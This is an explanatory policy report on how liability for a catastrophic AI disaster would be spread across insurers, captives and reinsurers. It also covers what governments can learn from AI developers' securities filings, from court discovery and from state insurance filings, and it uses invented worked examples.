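# What Governments Can Learn About Insurance and Other Risk Transfer for Catastrophic AI Liability

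## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe, and what a government needs to know

Liability insurance pays the damages a business owes when its products or work harm other people. Companies that develop advanced AI systems buy it, much as airlines and nuclear plant operators do. If an AI system causes or helps cause a disaster, such as a long power grid failure or the release of a dangerous pathogen, and a court holds the developer liable, the developer's insurance becomes a public matter. The damages could exceed that insurance, and possibly everything the developer owns. Catastrophic AI liability means legal liability on that scale.

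Who would pay for an AI catastrophe depends largely on private risk transfer contracts, in which one party takes on some or all of another's possible loss, usually for a fee. A large developer's losses may be spread across many such contracts, some between companies it has never dealt with.

### How one liability reaches many payers

A liability policy has a limit, which is the most it pays, and usually a retention, which is the first part of a loss that the policyholder bears itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market whose authors include staff of insurers, universities and AI developers, notes that a policyholder typically handles claims within a "self-insured" retention itself, including the legal defence. A federal court in Utah held in January 2015 that such a policyholder keeps its own risk up to the agreed amount.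 *Excess Coverage and Deductibles* (PropertyCasualty360, 2015) concludes from this that a retention is not insurance, so a list of a company's insurance policies can leave it out.

Few insurers want to provide a very large limit alone, so brokers stack policies in layers to form a tower. Each layer pays only after losses have used up the one below it. Different insurers may provide different layers, as the insurance broker Lockton's *Glossary of insurance terms* explains. A captive, which is an insurance company owned by the business it insures, may provide a layer low in the tower.

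Insurers then buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. The insurer pays a premium to pass on, or "cede", part of its risk to a reinsurer. The reinsurer can do the same with another reinsurer, which is called retrocession. *The Breadth and Scope of the Global Reinsurance Market* (2014), a report by the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, stresses that each of these contracts binds only the two parties to it. The policyholder generally has no rights against the reinsurer. The insurer owes the whole claim whether or not its reinsurer pays, and it usually must pay the claim before collecting from the reinsurer.

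An invented example shows what this does to a large loss. A developer owes $5 billion for a single event. It retains the first $100 million. Its captive covers the next $200 million and has reinsured $150 million of that with an offshore company. Ten insurers share the next $700 million equally and cede 60% of it, or $420 million, to reinsurers, who retrocede a quarter of that, or $105 million. The tower stops at $1 billion. Suppose for now that every contract pays in full.

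| Who | Owes at first ($m) | Recovers from others ($m) | Bears in the end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, retention | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Captive | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Captive's offshore reinsurer | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Ten insurers | 700 | 420 | 280 |
| Their reinsurers | 420 | 105 | 315 |
| Retrocession | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| Developer, above the tower | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

The developer bears $4.15 billion of the $5 billion in the last column, or 83% of the damages, even though it has a billion-dollar tower. Its share consists of its retention, the $50 million that stays in its captive, and the $4 billion above the top layer. Outside companies pay the other $850 million.

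The first column shows gross exposure, the amount owed before any recovery from reinsurance, and the last shows net exposure. Both matter, but summing gross figures counts the same dollars again each time a contract passes them on. The gross column totals $5.675 billion, and a government that added up the gross figures from everyone in the chain would overstate the total exposure by $675 million.

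A billion-dollar tower is a generous assumption for AI, though not for insurance in general. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the largest single liability and property policies in the low billions, for airlines and nuclear operators, and the most cover that any one company can assemble at about $20 billion. Policies written specifically for AI are much smaller, with Trout and colleagues reporting limits of up to $50 million, less than the $70 million that each of the ten insurers has put up in the example. The largest AI companies have struggled to buy as much cover as they want, according to Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), and some have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

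### Five questions

The table is tidy because someone made it up. To fill in a real one, a government would need answers to five questions.

1. Who is on risk, meaning who has promised to pay?
2. For how much, gross and net?
3. Does the wording respond, meaning does the policy cover this kind of loss?
4. Can the payer pay?
5. Which other policies would the same event strike?

Even the companies in the chain may not know who would bear a loss. Most reinsurance runs through treaties, which are standing agreements under which the reinsurer takes a share of a whole class of business without reviewing each policy. A reinsurer can therefore cover part of an AI developer's liability without knowing the developer's name, although it usually has a right to audit the insurer's portfolio. The alternative is facultative reinsurance, where the reinsurer examines a single risk and accepts or declines it.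 Insurers generally use this for large or unusual risks, according to the Federal Insurance Office, and a leading AI developer's liability is surely both large and unusual.

The amounts are simple to calculate only when the reinsurance is proportional, meaning that the reinsurer takes the same share of the premiums and the losses (25% of each in the Office's illustration). In the example here, each of the ten insurers owes $70 million gross, passes $42 million to reinsurers and keeps $28 million. But many insurers also buy "excess of loss" reinsurance, which pays when their losses exceed a set threshold, and one common type adds together the losses on every policy hit by the same event. An insurer with that kind of treaty cannot state its net exposure to the developer as a fixed number, because it depends on how much the event costs the insurer on its other policies.

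Policy exclusions can increase the developer's share. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures, and these are among the likelier causes of a $5 billion judgment. If the disaster in the example were a grid failure and the $700 million layer excluded infrastructure failures, the developer's share would rise from $4.15 billion to $4.85 billion, even if its captive paid.

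An insurer may also owe money for an AI risk it never priced, because many policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. This is called silent cover, and courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy is ambiguous. Affirmative cover, by contrast, expressly covers AI losses.

The policies in a tower may also differ in wording. An upper policy often "follows form", meaning it adopts the terms of the policy below except where its own terms differ, and those exceptions can decide a claim. The law firm Reed Smith's *Practical steps for managing complex insurance towers* describes layers with their own exclusions, and layers that start to pay only when the insurers underneath have paid their full limits. If the captive in the example settled for less than its $200 million, the ten insurers above it could use such a condition to argue that they owe nothing.

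How events are counted also affects how much each party pays. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, and Trout and colleagues point out that the usual tests, closeness in time and place, fit digital failures badly. If the ten insurers' limit applied to each event, with no annual cap, a court that found two large events would double what the insurers owed, to $1.4 billion. The developer would also pay its retention twice.

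Payers may be unable to pay what they owe, and a failure anywhere in the chain pushes the loss back towards the developer. If the retrocession failed, the reinsurers would bear the full $420 million; if they failed as well, the ten insurers would bear the full $700 million. If the captive's offshore reinsurer collapsed, the captive would have to find $150 million more, and the developer's own burden would reach $4.3 billion. US state rules partly protect an insolvent insurer's creditors by requiring its reinsurers to still pay what they owe, but the money goes to the insurer's estate rather than to the victims of the AI disaster.

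The remaining question is about accumulation, the total that one insurer, or the whole market, could owe from a single event across many policies, including those outside the tower. By the count Trout and colleagues use, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one model could produce claims against thousands of its users, many of them under silent cover. One of the ten insurers in the example might also insure 1,000 of the developer's customers. If each of them made a valid claim for $1 million, that insurer would owe $1 billion on policies that don't name the developer, more than fourteen times its gross share of the developer's own tower.

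### Why governments want the answers

The simplest reason is that victims need to be paid. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it has too few assets to pay a judgment, and in the example, $4.15 billion of the $5 billion depends on the developer having enough. Trout considered whether real companies could pay a $20 billion liability. He found it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail to pay, and quite plausible that many startups would. He used finances from mid-2025, which have changed a great deal since, but his point about startups' assets is less dated. Much of a startup's value lies in algorithms and in staff who can leave, and neither raises much money in a bankruptcy, so a high valuation before a disaster is a poor guide to what victims could collect afterwards.

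Insurance supervisors worry instead that the disaster might make insurers insolvent. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. A $70 million share of one tower is unlikely to threaten a large company, but losses on many policies at once might. Supervisors cannot test whether an insurer has enough capital for that combined exposure if nobody has measured it.

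Governments may also have to decide whether to provide a backstop, a public promise to pay losses above a set amount. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope, under strain, with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, and treat losses above $50 billion as nearly uninsurable in private markets. This is a rule of thumb that no catastrophe model yet supports. They also argue that a government is the insurer of last resort even if it has promised nothing, because it can't credibly refuse relief after a disaster. They emphasize the precedent of the terrorism insurance market after September 2001, when insurers withdrew, aircraft stood idle and major building projects stopped until the US government intervened.

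The hard part of designing a backstop is choosing the level of loss at which it starts. In the example, $1 billion looks right if the $700 million layer covers the event. If that layer turned out to exclude it, only the developer could pay for the uninsured losses below the point where public money begins. But if the backstop started lower, the state would take over losses that private insurers had already agreed to carry.

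The fourth reason concerns the developer's incentive to take care. In practice a company's liability stops at the value of its assets, as Trout (2024) observed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, so the threat of a larger judgment adds little. He proposed requiring developers to carry insurance well above what they could pay themselves, with government schemes for risks that no insurer could take. Premiums would make developers pay now for a remote and uncertain loss. But insurance also weakens the incentive to take care, because a company that has passed its losses to someone else has less reason to avoid them. Insurers try to limit this moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer (a retention), by pricing according to each customer's risk, and by requiring inspections and other conditions. Scholars have long disputed how well these measures work.

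Trout has since partly changed his position. His 2025 article finds that the race for market share and the neglect of rare disasters probably distort developers' behaviour more than a shortage of assets does. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, and he still favours an insurance mandate, limited to catastrophic risks, that developers could not meet through their own captive insurers. On either view, a regulator would want to know how much of a loss the developer has really passed on, which can't be learned from the size of its insurance tower, even if that is $1 billion.

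### What a regulator sees and what the public sees

An insurance regulator can compel reports only from the companies it licenses. In the United States, the regulators that matter most are those of the states. In the example, they could order the licensed insurers among the ten to hand over their policies and reinsurance contracts, and so establish most of the $700 million, before and after reinsurance. They have no comparable power over the developer's $100 million retention, or over the assets that would have to meet the $4 billion above the tower, because the developer is not an insurer.

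State regulators also see less of a risk as it passes from insurers to reinsurers. They supervise the reinsurers they license, but they reach unlicensed ones, which are typically foreign, only indirectly, through rules on when a US insurer may count those reinsurers' promises in its accounts. Much of the reinsurance business is abroad. The Griffith Insurance Education Foundation's *Beyond the Basics* (2026) lists five leading reinsurers with their 2025 premiums. Only Berkshire Hathaway is American; the others are German, Swiss and British. Together, the five took about half the premium of the world's top 40 reinsurers.

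Insurers, too, lack some of the information a government needs. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that act with little or no human oversight, was silent in March 2026. Many insurers have never asked their customers the questions that would reveal this exposure. A regulator must make these insurers work out their exposure before they can report it, whereas it can simply demand documents that already exist.

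The public sees far less than a government can. Insurance policies are private contracts, and what an insurer tells its supervisor in confidence does not become public just because a government holds it. Published insurance accounts mostly give totals for whole lines of business, which don't show a single developer's coverage. An outsider who wants to know about a particular developer has to start with what that developer has disclosed.

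## What AI developers have told investors and courts

US law can force a developer to reveal something about its insurance in two situations. To sell shares to the public, it must describe its business, finances and risks to investors. If it is sued in federal court, it must show the other side any insurance policy that might cover the judgment. Before 2026, the public could learn almost nothing about the specialist AI developers from disclosures to investors, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private companies.

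### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, before it first sells shares to the public. More than 90 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing describe risks.

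According to an article in National Law Review, Anthropic tells investors that its existing insurance may not be enough for the liability its models create through misuse, their own behaviour or use in high-risk settings. It says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It also warns that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to insure the harm from an AI catastrophe.

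That article and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* are both about the insurance passages, but neither reports a coverage limit, an insurer's name or a captive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* does not report any of these either. A government can conclude that Anthropic has some insurance and does not expect it to cover everything, but cannot tell whether the company has $50 million of cover or $5 billion.

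Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out to CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The remark about the whole industry is less routine because it concerns the market as well as the company, but it includes no figure.

Anthropic is far more precise about its own money. The filing, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. The total, $131.7 billion, is more than 30 times the $4.15 billion that the developer bore in the earlier example.

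The filing is most informative about whether the payer, Anthropic itself, can pay. Even that information needs care, because it describes Anthropic's finances on a single day. Anthropic has also promised cloud providers around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, by a Wall Street Journal count that the newsletter reproduces, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. A disaster bad enough to produce a huge judgment could also drive away customers. If Anthropic then went bankrupt, its suppliers and the victims would have claims on the same assets.

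The filing could affect whether an insurer pays a claim. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. An insurer that had sold Anthropic such a policy might refuse a claim by quoting Anthropic's concession that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Other AI policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, which is a problem for a company that keeps releasing new models. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic holds either kind of policy.

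### SpaceX, OpenAI and the technology giants

SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In its *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement dated 3 June 2026, SpaceX told investors that it does not typically insure its satellites, payloads or rockets and bears the full cost of losing them. Intelligent Insurer's *Flying naked* (2026), a trade magazine story, took the offering documents as a sign that SpaceX was underinsured and ready to pay for losses itself. But the passage on satellites and rockets concerns SpaceX's own property and does not show what insurance the company has for harm to other people.

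SpaceX is more specific about who would pay for cyberattacks and computer failures. It lists errors by AI agents among the causes and litigation among the costs, and it tells investors that it relies on its own funds for such losses and liabilities. The wording is loose, though, and SpaceX might still hold a cyber policy that pays part of a large loss.

SpaceX separately warns that Grok could produce harmful output, including hallucinations, help with cyberattacks and threats to people's safety, and that lawsuits could follow. That warning doesn't mention insurance, so an investor can't tell whether the company has no cover for these claims or saw no need to discuss it.

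By early June 2026, OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a share offering, the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported. A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft in private. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* explains that the company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. The SEC therefore already has whatever OpenAI has written about its insurance in the filing, but the public probably won't see it until 2027 or later.

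Alphabet and Microsoft have been public companies for decades, and both warn in their annual reports that AI could expose them to liability. Because they are so large, they are less likely to give details about their insurance. Companies have to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an amount below 5% of profit is unlikely to be material, although SEC staff warn against relying on it alone. Each company earns at least $100 billion a year, so its threshold would be at least $5 billion. On that test, either could buy the whole billion-dollar tower in the earlier example without telling investors.

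### Why a warning needs no number

The SEC's rule on risk factors, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment and to explain briefly how each one affects the company. The SEC discourages generic warnings, but a company does not have to estimate how large or likely a loss is, or say how much of it insurance would pay, so a sentence such as "our insurance may be insufficient" can be enough.

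The company's lawyers also have good reason to give a broad warning without stating the insurance limit. Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement, so a broad warning protects the company. A precise limit would add little protection, and it could be wrong by the next renewal. Disclosing the limit would also show potential plaintiffs how much money is available.

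Accounting rules produce more numbers, but mainly for losses that companies can already foresee. The US standard on loss contingencies, ASC 450-20, requires a company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company must describe it and either estimate the amount or state that it can't. If nobody has shown any sign of making a claim, the company need not disclose the potential claim unless it thinks someone will probably make it.

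Under these rules, a company records a loss such as Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over copyright, but not a loss from a power grid failure that has not happened. The same standard does not require companies to disclose that a risk is uninsured or underinsured, though it does not discourage them from doing so.

A third rule requires companies to file material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. Buying insurance is ordinary, so companies generally would not have to file their policies. The main exception is for contracts on which the business substantially depends, and it would be hard to argue that a developer depends on a $50 million policy as it depends on its cloud suppliers. Even when a company files a contract, it can redact terms that are immaterial and that it normally keeps private.

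This helps to explain why Anthropic's investors can read that it will spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, but not how much its insurers would pay after a disaster. The cloud contracts commit Anthropic's own cash, but its only certain cost for insurance is the premium, because the insurer would owe any payout up to the policy's limit.

Private companies have to disclose even less. They can raise money from institutions and wealthy individuals by filing a short notice with the SEC that lists details such as the amount raised and the directors' names. They must not deceive these investors, who can ask about insurance before investing, but they don't have to make the answers public. OpenAI has raised more than $185 billion since 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times, without publishing a prospectus.

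### What the press has reported

The best-known figure for an AI developer's insurance is OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. In October 2025 the Financial Times cited people familiar with the policy who said OpenAI had secured this cover with Aon's help (Insurance Journal, 2025). Another person said the amount was significantly lower. All of them agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI would need against a series of multibillion-dollar claims.

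Other outlets repeated the figure with more certainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* gives "about 300 million dollars" and leaves out the disagreement. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentions the dispute but describes Aon as the insurer. Aon is a broker, which arranges policies but does not pay claims, so the insurers carrying the risk remain unnamed. All three outlets were summarising the same Financial Times story, so their agreement does not make it more reliable.

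Even if the $300 million figure were undisputed, it would pay only 6% of the $5 billion in the earlier example, provided the policy covered that kind of disaster. The reports do not give the retention, or whether the limit applies to each claim or to the whole year, or whether legal costs count towards it. The figure is also more than a year old, and companies usually renew liability policies annually.

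The same Financial Times report said OpenAI was considering "self-insurance" by setting aside investors' money, and discussing a captive. A captive holds its own assets, whereas money that OpenAI earmarks stays in OpenAI, which could later spend it on computing. The Decoder mentions roughly $60 billion of investor funds, but that was about what OpenAI had raised by then, and nobody reported that it had reserved any particular part for claims.

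Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is a rare example of a developer paying a claim. When a California judge gave the deal preliminary approval, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would pay part of it from its own funds, according to Semafor. These accounts don't include how much, if anything, insurers contributed. Copyright claims are also a poor guide to how a catastrophe would be paid for, since they may fall under different policies from deaths or physical damage.

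A Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, reprinted as the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, mainly describes the insurance market as a whole. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, told the newspaper that it offers cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies were willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, head of the insurance broker Marsh Risk, said there was too little capacity for every kind of risk that the AI boom is creating, but that this was changing. Kevin Kalinich of Aon had made much the same complaint about cover for model developers a year earlier.

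These people sell or arrange insurance, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the gap. But Anthropic, which buys insurance, gives a similar account in a document that exposes it to lawsuits if it misleads investors. Given both accounts, it is unlikely that any developer has several billion dollars of affirmative AI cover. A government can therefore put a rough upper limit on a developer's cover without seeing its policies.

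The ceiling does not apply to silent cover. Brokers told the Wall Street Journal that AI companies also hold the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. These policies could pay for some AI losses if their wording allows it, but nobody has published their limits. Counting only AI policies could therefore understate what insurers might owe.

The newspaper also found that insurers sell specialist policies to major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors. Even a small policy can reassure them, because it shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. Officials who hear that a developer "has AI insurance" would want to ask for the policy's limit, which is the most it will pay.

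### What a lawsuit can uncover

Plaintiffs can get the actual policies. Rule 26(a)(1)(A)(iv) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires each party to let the others inspect and copy any insurance agreement under which an insurance business may have to pay all or part of a judgment, or reimburse someone who has paid it. The parties must do this without waiting for a request, normally within 14 days after they meet to plan the exchange of evidence. That meeting tends to happen in the first few months of a case.

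Plaintiffs in the earlier example would quickly learn more than any investor. They would see the ten insurers' policies, which total $700 million, and probably the captive's $200 million policy, since a captive is itself an insurance company. They would know who had promised to pay, up to what limits and above what retentions, and whether the $700 million layer excluded infrastructure failures.

Few people outside the case would see these disclosures. Federal Rule 5(d) bars the parties from filing them with the court until someone uses them in the case or the judge orders it, so the policies stay out of the public record until then. A judge can restrict their circulation further with a protective order. A government is entitled to them if it is a party, for example when a state attorney general sues a developer in federal court, but not merely because it has an interest in the outcome. When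 writers sued Anthropic in federal court, the disclosure rule entitled their lawyers to see any policy that might have helped pay a judgment, but the public had to learn from a newspaper that Anthropic was using its own money.

The rule also requires disclosure only of insurance that might pay in that case. A copyright suit may not reveal a policy that covers bodily injury. Semafor mentions a suit against OpenAI by the family of a teenager who died by suicide, and a case like that is more likely to reveal the policies that matter in a disaster with many deaths.

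A policy's wording does not show whether the insurer will pay. Insurers often tell a policyholder early on that they may refuse a claim, but the letter saying so is not an insurance agreement, which is what the federal rule requires defendants to disclose. In California's state courts, a plaintiff can find out whether the insurer disputes coverage, but not the substance of the dispute. The federal rule also does not require defendants to disclose how much of the coverage other claims and legal bills have already used up. New York's state courts do require defendants to disclose how much is left.

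The committee that drafted the original federal provision in 1970 deliberately excluded reserve funds that companies create to insure themselves, so the investors' money that OpenAI considered setting aside would not count. It also excluded promises by ordinary businesses to cover one another's losses. The rule doesn't cover a developer's application for insurance either, even though the developer would have used it to describe its models and safety record to the insurer.

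Plaintiffs who sue a developer rarely learn about reinsurance, because the developer usually has no copies of its insurers' reinsurance contracts and the insurers are not defendants. In the example, the plaintiffs would not see the $420 million that the ten insurers had passed to reinsurers, the $105 million of retrocession, or the captive's $150 million contract with an offshore company. If that offshore company were insolvent, they could not tell from the captive's $200 million policy. The rule's reference to reimbursement is broad enough that some courts have ordered insurers to produce their reinsurance agreements, but typically when the insurer itself was being sued.

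The biggest drawback for a government is that the policies that would pay out after a grid failure may stay private until someone sues over one. By then it is too late to set the level of a backstop or to find out whether insurers hold enough capital. Even a complete set of the developer's policies would not show how much those insurers owed to other companies hit by the same event. In the example, one insurer's largest exposure came from 1,000 policies held by the developer's customers. Only the insurer has all of those contracts on its books, and US insurers already report on their business to state regulators.

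## What US insurers already file with state regulators

Licensed US insurers file the wording of many of their policies with state regulators, along with quarterly and annual accounts. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the state regulators coordinate, runs the electronic system that most states use for policy wording and maintains the standard format for the accounts. Much of this material is public, so a government can read it without any new powers.

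### How policy wording reaches a regulator

A commercial insurance policy has a base form that sets out the coverage and add-on pages, called endorsements, that widen or narrow it. An AI exclusion is usually an endorsement. Many insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which drafts standard forms for the whole market and files them with state regulators.

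When an insurer can start using a new policy form depends on the state and the type of insurance. Under "prior approval", the insurer has to wait for the regulator's decision, although many states treat a form as approved if the regulator has not objected within a set time, often 30 or 60 days. Under "file and use", the insurer can sell policies on the new form as soon as it files it, and the regulator can object later. Some states let insurers file after they start using a form, or exempt many commercial forms altogether.

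The regulator checks whether the form complies with state law and whether it would mislead customers or treat them unfairly. It does not normally decide how much of a risk the industry should carry. State regulators oversee solvency and consumer protection and generally let insurers choose their risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper.

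Many states let the public search these filings for free through an NAIC website. A reader can often find the text of the form, the correspondence between insurer and regulator, and the outcome. But a filed form is a template. The insurer lists the customer's name, the limit, the retention and the premium on a separate page, called the declarations, which it fills in for each sale and does not file. Form filings can therefore help a reader judge whether a policy's wording covers a loss, but they don't show who has insured a developer or for how much.

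### The AI exclusions

ISO published a set of exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. Verisk described three of them in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), all for general liability insurance, the ordinary business policy that covers injury and damage to outsiders.

| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
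|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products already sold and work already finished |

CG 40 47 removes a small part of a contractor's cover, but it could remove nearly all of an AI developer's. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a note by the law firm Cohen Seglias, reports that the form's definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. That describes most of what a company like Anthropic sells. If the $700 million layer in the earlier example contained this exclusion, its ten insurers would have a strong argument for paying nothing after a grid failure caused by one of the developer's AI agents. CG 40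 48 would not exclude the same claim, because deaths and wrecked transformers are not advertising injury, so a count of "AI exclusions" is hard to interpret without knowing which form it covers.

Some insurers wrote their own AI exclusions. WR Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes coverage for liability from using or developing AI. It applies to three kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance, which covers managers sued over how they ran a company. AIG and Great American also filed exclusions, and AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims over generative AI to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

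On 23 April 2026, The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages, according to CSIS. The applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and the most approvals came from Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In some states, an approval can mean only that the deadline passed without an objection, so the 80% figure is weak evidence that regulators favored the exclusions.

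The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that reviewed filings up to 31 July 2026. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, and none in Minnesota, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The records cover general liability and other lines, such as umbrella policies and professional liability, although Bloomberg Law describes the total as a count of general liability exclusions. The number of insurers is much smaller than the number of records, because a company that files the same exclusion in 40 states can produce 40 records. CSIS puts the number of insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 at a little over 60.

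### Permission to exclude

An insurer may use an exclusion that is "in force" in this sense, but it doesn't have to. The ISO forms are optional, and an insurer that has cleared one with the state still decides whether to attach it to a given policy. The blog Smart Insurance AI (2026) reports that AIG told the Financial Times it had no plans to implement its exclusions for the time being. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. After Anthropic filed its prospectus that autumn, Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited.

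Insurers have good reasons to file AI exclusions early and wait to use them. Filing costs little, and approval lets them exclude AI quickly if claims rise, but using an exclusion could drive customers away. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in coverage disputes, told Insurance Journal that a policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk.

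The difference matters most for accumulation. In the earlier example, one insurer could owe $1 billion on policies held by 1,000 of the developer's customers. Even if that insurer has filed CG 40 47 in every state, it may have attached the form to all 1,000 policies or to none, so its exposure could be anywhere from zero to $1 billion. The insurer could count the policies that include the form, because a policy normally lists its endorsements by form number. A regulator could require this count, but a form filing doesn't include it.

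A search for AI exclusions also misses older, broad exclusions for cyber incidents, professional services or data loss, which Bloomberg Law warns can apply to AI claims without mentioning AI. It advises policyholders to worry more about these for now than about AI-specific exclusions. An insurer can also sometimes rely on ISO's filing instead of making its own, so a count of insurers' filings could understate how many may use the forms. The figure of 2,369 is a reasonable sign of the market's direction but has almost no value as an estimate of how much AI liability insurers have shed.

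### Why a developer's policy may never be filed

Of the 4,078 records, 3,955 concern types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. Form filings are therefore a much better guide to the insurance of a developer's customers than to the developer's own.

A developer may well buy cover in the surplus lines market, from insurers not licensed in its state. States allow this market for risks that licensed insurers decline, and generally exempt its policies from form and rate filing so that insurers can tailor cover to unusual risks. Trades Coverage looked only at filings by licensed insurers, and Rosanes thinks AI exclusions are probably more common outside the licensed market.

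Brokers normally have to look for a licensed insurer before they turn to surplus lines. A 2010 federal law waives that search for large buyers. To qualify, a company must have a professional risk manager, pay more than $100,000 a year in commercial property and liability premiums, and meet a size test. One way to meet the size test is to have a net worth above a threshold that started at $20 million and is adjusted for inflation. Anthropic would easily meet the size test.

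Licensed insurers don't file every policy either. Many states exempt policies for large commercial customers, on the theory that these customers have brokers and lawyers to protect their interests. New York's "Free Trade Zone" lets specially licensed insurers cover large or unusual risks without filing their forms and rates in advance. Large customers also negotiate their terms, and insurers and brokers often draft "manuscript" wording for a single policyholder, which many states don't require them to file. Even when an insurer starts from a filed exclusion, the developer's broker may persuade it to soften or remove the exclusion, and articles such as Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* urge policyholders to seek such changes.

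If six of the ten insurers in the example were surplus lines companies and the other four used a large-buyer exemption, the states would have no filed form for any of the $700 million.

States do receive some records of surplus lines insurance, because they tax it. The broker reports the placement to the policyholder's home state, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is California, where both have their headquarters. These reports usually identify the customer, the insurers and the premium. California keeps them confidential, so the public cannot use them, but state officials could probably learn from them which surplus lines insurers cover a local developer. The reports may be the best routine source a state has on which insurers are exposed.

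### What the accounts show of a $700 million layer

Every licensed US insurer files an annual statement in the NAIC's format, and so do US surplus lines insurers, which are licensed in their home states. The statement lists premiums, claims paid and reserves (money set aside for claims) for each line of business, and breaks down premiums and losses by state. There is no standard line for AI. A developer's liability policy would most likely fall under "other liability", a broad category that also includes directors' and officers' insurance, professional liability and umbrella policies.

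Suppose the ten insurers in the example charge 2% of the limit each year (an invented price). The layer then brings in $14 million a year, or $1.4 million for each insurer. The table shows how one insurer's share moves through its accounts, assuming it accepts the claim in full before the end of the disaster year.

| One insurer's share ($m) | Year before the disaster | Year of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
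| Premium | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Premium passed to reinsurers | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Reserve for the claim, gross | 0 | 70 |
| Due from reinsurers | 0 | 42 |
| Reserve for the claim, net | 0 | 28 |

US accounting rules let insurers set up loss reserves for events that have happened but not for a catastrophe that might happen later. In the year before a disaster, a promise to pay $70 million therefore has no loss reserve and appears in the accounts only as $1.4 million of premium. That premium is combined with others in a line where a large insurer may collect billions, so even an analyst who knew about the policy could not find it there. The $70 million appears only after the disaster, when it is already widely known.

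In Schedule F, the part of the statement on reinsurance, the insurer lists each of its reinsurers, where they are based, how much premium it has passed to them, how much they owe it, how much of that is overdue, and what collateral they have posted. This helps regulators judge whether the reinsurers can pay, because it shows how heavily the insurer relies on each one and which ones pay late. But each reinsurer's entry combines business from every line of insurance. The $42 million that reinsurers would owe on this policy after the disaster does not appear in Schedule F beforehand, because nothing is due yet. The $105 million of retrocession never appears in the ten insurers' statements, because it is a contract between other companies.

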